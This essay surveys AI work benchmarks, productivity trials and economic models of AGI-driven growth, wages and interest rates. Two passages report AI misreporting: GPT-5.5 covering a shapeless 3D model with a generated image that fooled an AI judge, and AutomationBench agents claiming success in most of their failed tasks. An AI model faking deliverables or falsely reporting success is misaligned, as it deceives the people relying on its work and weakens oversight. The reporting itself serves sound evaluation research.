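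In the first GDPval results, from autumn 2025, the graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 39%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives dozens of scores but none for GDPval.

Work that loses on GDPval can still be usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues had a second group of experts review GPT-5's losing entries, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic". GDPval's comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable habits (Grok sometimes referred to itself by name). Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a lead of a few points means little.

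### Freelance projects judged by the client's standard

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used complete freelance projects instead. The researchers bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, along with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's delivered work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took over 100 hours. Many of the projects involve 3D models, animation, architecture or audio.

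Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept each AI deliverable as the commissioned work, and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's. The majority decides. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. Among the failures, one agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and another project showed a house whose design changed from one view to the next. About 18% of deliverables included corrupted files.

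By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Some of the improvement came from a better setup. Each agent now had up to 24 hours on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI criticised the agent's work until it met the second AI's standards or the budget ran out. Astra and Fable 5.2 came out after these results, so the best rate in December 2026 is probably higher than 15.8%.

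The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge calibrated on older models. The judge ranked the models correctly but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human evaluators passed. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had made a shapeless 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to catch this, and AI agents are still weak at operating 3D software. This is a reason to be suspicious of automatic scores for this sort of work, especially when a new model does surprisingly well.

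### Workflows checked by a program

Two newer tests avoid human judges by choosing tasks with results that a program can check.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) simulates 47 business applications, such as email, calendars, customer databases and accounting tools. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, which sells software for connecting such applications. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to find the company's policy on which meetings take priority, rename the lower-priority one, and post a summary with both ID numbers in the right Slack channel. It gets no partial credit, and it fails if it also does something it shouldn't, such as emailing the whole company to reach one person.

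The best model in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra in September, compared with 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 18.1% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These percentages come from tasks designed to be hard, so they don't measure the share of business workflows that AI can handle. Shepard and Salimans started from workflows that Zapier's customers had found difficult, had AI models write tasks based on them, and then made the easy ones harder with irrelevant records, misleading names and conflicting rules. On a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%.

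Their most useful finding is that models usually reported success when they had failed. This happened in 72% of Opus's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. In a typical failure, an agent processed most of a list of twelve emails and then wrote a summary as if it had finished. An owner who checked only the jobs the agent flagged as doubtful would miss most of its mistakes.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses longer tasks. More than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks, from 55 fields including finance, engineering, medicine and film. Scripts compare the agent's files with a hidden reference. On many tasks, the agent scores zero unless it meets a particular condition. For instance, instructions for a cutting machine get zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the rest of the cut is.

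The best agent in the first results, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed 24% of the public tasks. It passed 38% of the easiest group and none of the hardest. Sun and colleagues also found that an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had misunderstood the task or chosen a bad approach in about three-quarters of its failures, which suggests that it lacked knowledge of the field more than the ability to carry out a plan.

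Astra's score of 59.3% on this test is an average that includes partial credit, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, a leaderboard from a company that helps fund the benchmark. Astra fully completed 34.2% of the tasks. Such a gap is expected on long tasks. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it earns 95% of the partial credit on average but completes the whole task only about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

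Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a revised version, has 122 public tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon leads, completing 45.9% of them, and Astra completed 42.6%. Astra scored 34.2% on the earlier version, but its rise probably has more to do with the changed set of tasks than with any improvement in Astra, so scores from the two versions shouldn't be put on one trend line.

| Test | Best score at launch | Later high score | What the AI must do |
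|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (autumn 2025) | 84.9% (April 2026) | Match or beat a professional's document in a grader's opinion |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) | Deliver a project a client would accept, as good as the freelancer's |
| AutomationBench | 9.9% (April 2026) | 41.4% (September 2026) | Leave every record in every application correct |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% (June 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026, revised tasks) | Meet every condition checked by a script |

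### How one model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals 84.9% of the time on GDPval, completed 24% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and passed 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index. A reader who saw only one of these results might think that most office workers were about to lose their jobs or that AI was nearly useless, depending on which result it was.

Task length can't explain much of the gap between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The Index's freelance projects take longer than GDPval's tasks, and models did do worse on GDPval's longer tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Index doesn't fall as projects get longer, and may even rise slightly. Models still fail to transcribe a piece of music, which is quick work for a skilled musician, but can finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons,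 which work well for software, therefore don't carry over to freelance work in general.

The kind of work probably matters more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models can produce by writing text and code. Many of the freelance projects require looking at a moving image or rotating a 3D object, noticing what is wrong and fixing it. In Agents' Last Exam, about a third of the public tasks are meant for graphical software, but Sun and colleagues found that agents mostly tried to use scripts instead.

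The tests also differ in what they accept. A GDPval grader can prefer an AI's report with a small mistake if the human's report is worse overall, whereas AutomationBench fails an agent for one wrong field.

Another difference is how much the agent is told. GDPval's requests explain where to find the data, how to approach the work and what the result should look like. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 had to work these things out for itself and did worse. The plumbing company's owner would give his bookkeeper even less detail, because she already knows the customers.

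Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar test. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole profession. This is the main reason not to read any of these scores as the share of a job that AI can take over. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, though both are a large part of many jobs.

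Epoch AI has tried to capture more of the messiness of real work by testing models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In February 2026, one of its researchers found that AI failed every task he tried to hand over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra were meeting 65% of the requirements on a broader set of tasks. That is fast progress, but the score again gives partial credit, and one small research organisation isn't typical of the economy.

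### When is it worth asking the AI?

A success rate becomes a saving in time only after subtracting the work of instructing the AI and checking what it produces. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Instructing the AI takes 10 minutes and checking its work takes 15. If the work is wrong, the worker throws it away and does the task by hand. With p as the chance that the AI succeeds,

expected time = 10 + 15 + 60 × (1 − p) = 25 + 60(1 − p) minutes

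This is less than 60 minutes only if p is above 25 ÷ 60, or about 42%. At a 30% success rate, the worker loses an average of 7 minutes per task, even though she saves 35 minutes when the AI succeeds. At a 90% success rate, she saves an average of 29 minutes per task.

Patwardhan and colleagues did this calculation with measured times. Their tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an AI's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its work in under five minutes, about 90 times as fast as a person, so the threshold success rate was about 28%. GPT-4o, with a success rate of 12.5%, would have made the experts slower, while GPT-5, at 39%, would have made them 1.12 times as fast. If GPT-5.5 took no longer than GPT-5 and its work took equally long to review, its 84.9% success rate would cut the average time per task from 404 minutes to about 175.

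So a model's usefulness does not rise steadily with its capability. A model that improves from 10% to 25% on such tasks is still not worth using, but a later gain of 15 points may save hours. This could explain why some people who tried AI early dismissed it, while others in the same job now depend on it.

The formula can underestimate the time AI saves, because people can often repair bad work instead of starting again. If a repair takes 20 minutes, the worker in the example spends at most 45 minutes, and the AI saves time even if it never gets anything completely right. Whether bad work can be repaired depends on the task. A report with a weak conclusion is easy to fix, but a 3D model with the wrong structure may not be.

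This calculation is too generous because it assumes that the worker catches every mistake. Suppose the AI succeeds 90% of the time and she overlooks one failure in five. Over 50 tasks she saves about 25 hours and misses one wrong result on average. She still does very well if the mistake is a typo, but if it is in a tax return that takes 30 hours to correct, she would have been better off doing all 50 tasks by hand, assuming she makes no such mistakes herself. Models that report success when they have failed make this problem worse.

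### Experienced developers who were slower with AI

The formula predicts the results if people use AI sensibly and know how good it is, while randomised experiments measure the actual results. Researchers randomly choose who gets AI, or which tasks people may use it for, so on average the two groups differ only in their access to AI. A difference in results larger than chance would produce can therefore be attributed to AI.

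The best-known example is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large, mature software projects. The programmers listed 246 bugs and features they wanted to work on, which typically took about two hours each. For each one, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Those allowed to use it usually worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

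The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

The effect on speed is specific to these developers and to models that are now obsolete. The developers knew their code extremely well, so they worked fast without AI, and their projects had high, largely unwritten standards. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and cleaning up the rest. In the formula's terms, doing the task by hand took little time, checking took a long time, and p was low.

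The error in the developers' own estimates may matter for longer. Many claims about AI's usefulness depend on people's impressions of how much time they save. One forecast of automated coding, for example, draws on surveys of Anthropic's staff. If careful professionals who have just finished the work can be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, such surveys are weak evidence. But METR tested only one group, many of whom were still getting used to the tools, so its result doesn't show that people always overestimate the time they save.

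Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The repeat covered over 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new recruits was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

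The estimates are probably too low, because developers had become more reluctant to work without AI as it became more useful. Some declined to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. These are presumably the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that it could no longer measure by how much with this design.

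### Trials in other kinds of work

Earlier trials with weaker models mostly found benefits. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access finished about 40% faster, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance. But the tasks suited AI well, because they took under half an hour and needed no knowledge of a particular company.

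*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In product development, those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher. On another task, chosen so that GPT-4 would tend to give a plausible but wrong answer, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right, which suggests that even skilled professionals can miss its errors.

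The usual example from customer support is *Generative AI at Work*, in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant at different times. Agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour once they had it. The newest and least skilled improved by about a third, and the most experienced hardly at all. The study wasn't a randomised trial, though people often describe it as one. Its comparison is convincing if the timing was unrelated to how agents were about to perform, which the researchers could test only indirectly.

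Trials in ordinary companies tend to be less precise than these. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. Access to an AI coding assistant increased the number of completed tasks by 26%, but the standard error was about 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. This result is compatible with METR's first trial because the programmers in the larger study were less expert on average in the code they were changing, and the study counted completed tasks instead of measuring time per task. The count can rise if people split their work into smaller pieces.

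None of these trials used anything like the agents of late 2026. It takes months to recruit people, run an experiment and write it up, and by then several new models have come out. The tests built from paid work are quicker, so they give a better idea of what current AI can do. But they don't involve workers, so they can't show what people do with it.

### What happens outside the experiment

A trial measures the people in it while everything around them stays the same. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, in which a randomly chosen group got an AI tool inside their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the trial, those who used the tool spent about two hours less on email each week, but the researchers detected no change in what work people did or how much. An employee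 can answer email faster without asking anyone, but she can't abolish the weekly meeting or take over half of a colleague's job on her own, and these are the changes that might save a firm a lot of money.

In one of the few trials to randomise whole firms, Kim, Kim and Koning (*Mapping AI into Production*, 2026) took 515 start-ups and showed a randomly chosen group of them how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. That group found 44% more uses for AI, and its average revenue was 1.9 times the control group's. The trial therefore measured the effect of knowing how to use AI rather than of having it. Revenue among young start-ups is extremely unequal, so a few successes can move the average a lot, and start-ups have fewer old routines to give up than established firms. Still, the result suggests that experiments on individuals may miss most of the benefit.

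Experiments that last an afternoon or a few months can also miss harms that build up slowly. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance, and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. If the same happens in ordinary jobs, a firm could work at the same speed this year but in five years have staff who are less capable and worse at checking the AI's work.

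Other effects fall on people outside the study. A programmer who writes twice as much code with AI looks twice as productive, but her colleagues have to review it. If AI helps one freelancer win more contracts, freelancers without it might otherwise have won some of them, so the gain to the treated group would overstate the gain to everyone. Experiments can also understate the gain. If bookkeeping becomes cheap, the plumbing company might order a weekly cash-flow forecast it couldn't afford before, and an experiment on existing bookkeeping tasks wouldn't measure the value of that forecast.

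Fixed sets of tasks go out of date for the same reason. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that clients are asking for different services and combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. The Remote Labor Index samples the kind of projects clients bought before this shift.

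## Economic models of AGI and what interest rates imply

Trials measure how much time AI saves the people in them. To estimate the effect on a whole economy, economists also need to know how many tasks AI affects, how often firms will use it, and how much the work AI doesn't affect limits total output.

### Adding up savings on individual tasks

The simplest approach multiplies a task's share of total costs by the percentage AI saves on that task. If the plumbing company spends 2% of its budget on bookkeeping and AI makes bookkeeping 30% cheaper, its total costs fall by 0.6%. Adding up such savings over every task in an economy gives the approximate rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital.

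Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, did this in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His estimate for the following ten years was

TFP gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving = 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

or less than 0.07% a year, which would be almost invisible in economic data.

Acemoglu calculated both inputs by multiplying two estimates. He took 19.9% of tasks to be within AI's reach and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed a 27% saving in labour costs, based on early trials in writing and customer support. Labour made up about 53.5% of the cost of the affected work, so the saving on the total cost of that work was 14.4%.

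The 23% is the weakest of these numbers. It comes from research by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system for each task. A language model can do many tasks as soon as a firm subscribes, so more of its uses should be profitable.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, use a version of the same formula with newer inputs:

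TFP gain ≈ s × m × d × a

Here s is labour's share of income, m is the share of work that AI can affect, d is how often people use AI for that work, and a is the cost saving from each use. The saving is in logarithms, so 0.45 means that the cost falls by 36%. The table puts Acemoglu's numbers in the same form, except that his a is an ordinary percentage.

| | s | m | d | a | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
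| Acemoglu, after ten years | 0.535 | 0.199 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.66% |
| Mid-2026 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.3% |
| 2030, modest scenario | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| 2030, substantial scenario | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 3.2% |
| 2030, extreme scenario | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 14.4% |

On the mid-2026 inputs, AI had already delivered a little under half of Acemoglu's ten-year gain in about two years. Even the modest scenario passes his total by the start of 2030, so his estimate looks too low, though not absurdly so. The mid-2026 figures are rough because m comes from how people use Claude at work and d from surveys of whether firms use AI at all. The 2030 values are assumptions, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The final row uses the same method as Acemoglu but is more than 20 times his figure, so the disagreement is about how capable AI will be and how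 fast firms will adopt it.

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms respond to higher productivity by investing more. Depending on the scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher than it would be without AI. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that in the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15% a year by 2030 and unemployment is nearly 12%.

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. But the economist Alex Tabarrok points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) that workers as a group would earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because total income would be 32% higher (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Compared with a world without AI, pay would be 11.5% lower in office and professional jobs, such as the plumbing company's bookkeeper, and 34% higher in all other jobs, including its plumbers.

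The model leaves out robotics, recessions and financial crises. *What will our economic future look like?* also lists criticisms from outside economists that Anthropic has not yet addressed. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. The scenarios differ little until after 2027, so economic data that show little unusual change in 2026 are compatible with all three.

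### Weak links

Multiplying shares by savings works well for small changes, but AGI would be a large one. If bookkeeping, scheduling and advertising all became free, the plumbing company would still need someone to fix the pipes. Fixing pipes would then be its *weak link*, a task that limits the output of the whole process because AI can't speed it up.

How much a weak link matters depends on how easily an economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if tasks are useless except in fixed proportions and higher if they can replace each other. Korinek and colleagues use a value of one half. In the simplest model with that value, if AI makes a share s of tasks g times as productive and people put the same effort as before into the rest, output is multiplied by

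Y = 1 ÷ (s/g + 1 − s)

When AI makes those tasks costless, g is infinite and this becomes 1/(1 − s).

| Share of tasks (s) | AI is 10 times as productive | Tasks are costless | Tasks are costless and all freed workers move to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half of all tasks, making it infinitely good at them adds very little economic value over making it ten times better than people. Extending it from 90% of tasks to 99% is worth far more. This is an economic reason for definitions of AGI to require breadth, so that high scores in other domains can't make up for a zero in one.

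The gain in the last column, where output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s)², depends heavily on whether the people whose work AI takes over can do other jobs. If former bookkeepers can fix pipes, the shortage of plumbers eases. Otherwise they add nothing to output, and the gain is closer to the one in the previous column.

Most current definitions of AGI leave out physical work, so the formula also suggests a rough limit on output. Office and professional occupations employ 62.4% of US workers. If AI did all of that work for free and everyone else carried on as before, output would be 1/(1 − 0.624), or about 2.7 times today's level. Spread over 15 years, that is growth of less than 7% a year. If every displaced worker could switch to the remaining jobs, output would be about seven times today's level.

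Charles Jones, a co-author of the Anthropic model, used weak links in 2011 to help explain why poor countries are so much poorer than rich ones. A factory needs electricity, transport, spare parts and security all at once, and a serious failure in any of them can ruin the benefit of the others. More recently, he and Christopher Tonetti applied the idea to automation, assuming an elasticity even lower than one half, which makes weak links matter more.

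The elasticity is too uncertain to be a good basis for strong conclusions. Korinek and colleagues take their value from an estimate covering only three broad groups of occupations, and published estimates range from below one to above one. If the elasticity is one, the model predicts infinite output when even 2% of tasks become costless. That prediction is plainly wrong for a small set of tasks such as bookkeeping, but nobody has observed an economy in which half of all tasks suddenly became nearly free.

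### Why growth could explode

Economists who write about AI usually define "explosive" growth as 30% a year, roughly ten times the historical rate. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, uses economic history to argue that explosive growth from AI is worth taking seriously. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up over thousands of years. Around 1880, families in richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, which broke the loop. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more AI systems even if its population doesn't grow.

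Automating production removes one limit on growth. In a standard model with labour's share at 60%, doubling the amount of capital while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 2^0.4, or 32%. Each new machine adds less than the last because there are too few people to use it. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, doubling the machines doubles output. Growth no longer slows, and it settles at

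growth rate = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Full automation leads to very fast growth only if the machines are also cheap relative to what they produce. The US economy has about $3.50 of capital for every dollar of annual output. If a fully automated economy had the same ratio, invested 25% of its output and lost 5% of its capital to wear each year, it would grow at 0.25 ÷ 3.5 − 0.05, or about 2% a year. To grow 20% a year with the same rates of investment and wear, it would need each dollar of chips and robots to produce a dollar of output a year.

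Automating research as well can make the growth rate keep rising. Estimates by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors imply that doubling research input eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Suppose machines do all the production and research, and the economy doubles in ten years. It can now do twice as much research, so productivity rises by 25% and the next doubling takes only eight years. The doublings after that take 6.4 and 5.1 years. Infinitely many doublings would take 50 years in total, at which point output would be infinite. Infinite output is impossible, and the arithmetic assumes that new research raises productivity immediately. But it shows how growth could accelerate even though ideas get harder to find.

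In Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments and conclude that partial automation can cause a surge in growth if it happens within about ten years. Under the weak-link formula, if half of all tasks became costless over five years, output would double, which is 15% growth a year. Growth would fall back once those tasks were automated.

Models disagree about how much automation is enough:

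| Source | Share of tasks automated | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| A model in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* | 8% | Long-run growth doubles |
| The same model | 13% | Explosive |
| Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* | 30% | May exceed 20% a year |
| The same model | 50–70% | Above 30% a year |

The lowest thresholds come from a model with strong feedback from research, especially research on computer hardware, and an elasticity of one, which rules out weak links. In the Anthropic model's extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of all tasks by 2030, but its help with general research has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6%. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the effects on innovation a likely lower bound, partly because new ideas in their model never automate anything. Korinek has also worked with Davidson and Halperin on a model that allows an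 explosion, so the same economist can get either result depending on whether the model includes feedback from research.

Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that standard theory allows growth of any speed. They also think AI capabilities are already exploding. But Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. They say that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

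- AI automates tasks quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and technology advances explosively.

The second condition is the weak-link problem applied to what people buy. When AI makes legal advice or films nearly free, people may spend most of what they save on houses, nursing and meals with friends. These would then make up a larger share of the economy, so growth would depend more on things AI hasn't made cheaper.

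The five conditions may not all be necessary. Output can surge while firms replace labour with capital, even if research hardly speeds up. The Anthropic model reaches 15% growth with a tiny contribution from ordinary research, although building AI as capable as the model assumes would probably require AI to improve itself. Requiring all five conditions therefore makes rapid growth look slightly less likely than it is, but the list is still a good guide to what anyone predicting rapid growth has to explain.

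Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about income levels instead of growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year would double income in 15 years, while 16.6% would multiply it by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30. Someone who predicts growth of 15% or more for decades should be able to describe what people would buy with a hundred times today's income. Moll and Imas have bet that real US GDP per person won't grow by 15% in any year through 2033.

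Restrepo (2025) models a more distant future in which computers can do all economically valuable work. He separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for continued growth, from "supplementary" work, which isn't. As computing power expands, machines take over all bottleneck work, and output then grows in line with computing power. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but their pay approaches the cost of the computing that would replace them. If running an AI bookkeeper costs $20,000 a year, no firm has a reason to pay a person much more for the same work. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. In this model, weak links delay the change but don't prevent it, so they matter much more for forecasts of the next 15 years than for forecasts of the next hundred.

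### Thresholds for organisations of AI agents

All these models start from the share of tasks that AI can do, but a firm is more than a collection of tasks. Shane Legg, whose definition of minimal AGI compares one agent with one person, has now helped model what happens when agents and people work in groups. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) distinguishes *competence*, or skill at particular tasks, from *coordination*, or how well agents work together as a firm grows.

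Their main example has two tasks, coding and writing. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, so a weak score drags the result down:

L = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder or writer working alone scores 1.8 overall. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each task, so it scores 5 overall. An AI that scored 3 on both tasks would outperform each of these people but not the firm. Benchmarks that compare one model with one person don't measure the gap between the AI and the firm.

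Coordination determines how big a firm should be. Bigger firms can divide up the work better, but they also have more meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals. In the example, the best number of workers is

m = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

where c is the firm's average coordination score. Coders and writers score 0.75, which gives a best size of six. A score of 0.9 gives about 17, and 0.99 gives 174. At a score of 1 the limit disappears, and each agent produces more the bigger the firm gets. A firm of AI agents that crossed this line could grow until it supplied an entire market.

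The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are poor at both tasks but help others work together. The table shows how the humans fare in four AI regimes, with wages measured relative to the cost of running one copy of the AI.

| AI | Its competence | Its coordination | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Specialists earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41 |
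| Minimal AGI | Average person working alone | Average person | All keep their jobs, but specialists earn 2.90 and coordinators 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | Above the best people | Average person | Specialists earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48 |
| Supercooperative | Average person working alone | Past the threshold | Specialists keep their jobs, some coordinators lose theirs |
| Superintelligence | Above the best people | Past the threshold | Specialists keep their jobs, coordinators lose theirs |

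In the model's minimal AGI regime, nobody loses a job, but pay falls by 30% for specialists and 46% for coordinators. Firms can copy AI for the cost of computing, so output becomes plentiful and its price falls. People's combinations of skills are still useful, but no longer scarce enough to earn a large premium. When AI becomes much more competent but still coordinates badly, good managers earn more than specialists. They lose this advantage if AI becomes good at coordination too.

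In a note about the research, Imas concludes that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. This prediction is useful because it can be tested, but it depends on how far wages can fall. In the paper's main example, a person who doesn't work gets the equivalent of 0.25, so wages can fall a long way before anyone would rather stop working. In another example, that fallback is worth 1, and wages are already as low as people will accept. They stay the same even as the AI's skills rise from 3 to about 3.3 and a firm gradually replaces all of its specialists.

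Korinek and colleagues find something similar for a different reason. Employers are often reluctant to cut pay, and the longer they wait, the more of AI's effect appears as lost jobs. In countries with strong unions or generous unemployment benefits, employment might well fall before wages do. Even without either, firms could stop hiring before they cut anyone's salary.

In the model by Imas and colleagues, a small improvement in AI coordination can have a very large effect. As coordination rises from 0.80, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until it reaches about 0.85. At that point firms made up only of AI become cheaper than human firms, and all twelve lose their jobs. This threshold matters for whether AGI is a milestone, because it challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that no level of capability is special.

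If real economies work like this, people who track only AI's current impact could see little change in their data until shortly before a sudden one. They would need to measure a capability, and a definition of AGI that ignored coordination would not help them. This is the main point of *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), the companion essay by the same three authors.

But nobody knows how to measure a real AI's coordination score, or whether 0.85 in the model corresponds to anything a laboratory could test. The jump is also so sharp because the model assumes that all copies of the AI are identical and that competing firms respond immediately. Real firms differ in their costs and customers, so they would probably switch at different times. The paper presents its results as scenarios, not forecasts.

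Evidence suggests that AI agents still coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which groups of agents failed at 41–87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents made sequential planning 39–70% worse. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, rather than to single agents working for a long time. Poor coordination may help explain why very capable models have changed the economy so little, though slow adoption could produce the same pattern. A direct test of coordination would be to give a hundred copies of the same agent a project that ten can finish, and measure whether output per agent rises or falls.

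### What interest rates imply

Investors have an incentive to anticipate rapid growth before it appears in the economic data. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that investors' expectations should be visible in *real interest rates*, which are interest rates minus expected inflation.

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today, and may want to borrow against that future income. Firms want to borrow too, to build the factories and data centres that rapid growth would make profitable. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates have to rise. A standard formula for this is

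r = δ + θg + p

where r is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their spending, and θ is how strongly they prefer steady spending to a sharp rise later. The last term, p, is the annual chance of a catastrophe that would make savings worthless. If δ is 1%, θ is 1 and there is no risk of catastrophe, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% implies 11%.

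The argument includes a term for catastrophe, since people who expect AI to kill everyone also have no reason to save for retirement. Both the hopeful and the fearful versions of transformative AI should therefore push interest rates up. Low long-term rates would suggest that investors expect neither.

Share prices are a worse guide than interest rates, as Halperin told Roytburg. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies at the time, and competition could keep their profits low even if their products transformed the world. A share's value also depends on how much investors discount future profits, so the higher interest rates that come with AGI could make Nvidia's shares fall.

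Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real interest rates. He told Roytburg in September 2026 that, by this rule, the growth of 10% or more that some AI executives predict would mean real rates near 10%. Rates were far below that, but they had risen by three to four points since 2021, a very large change.

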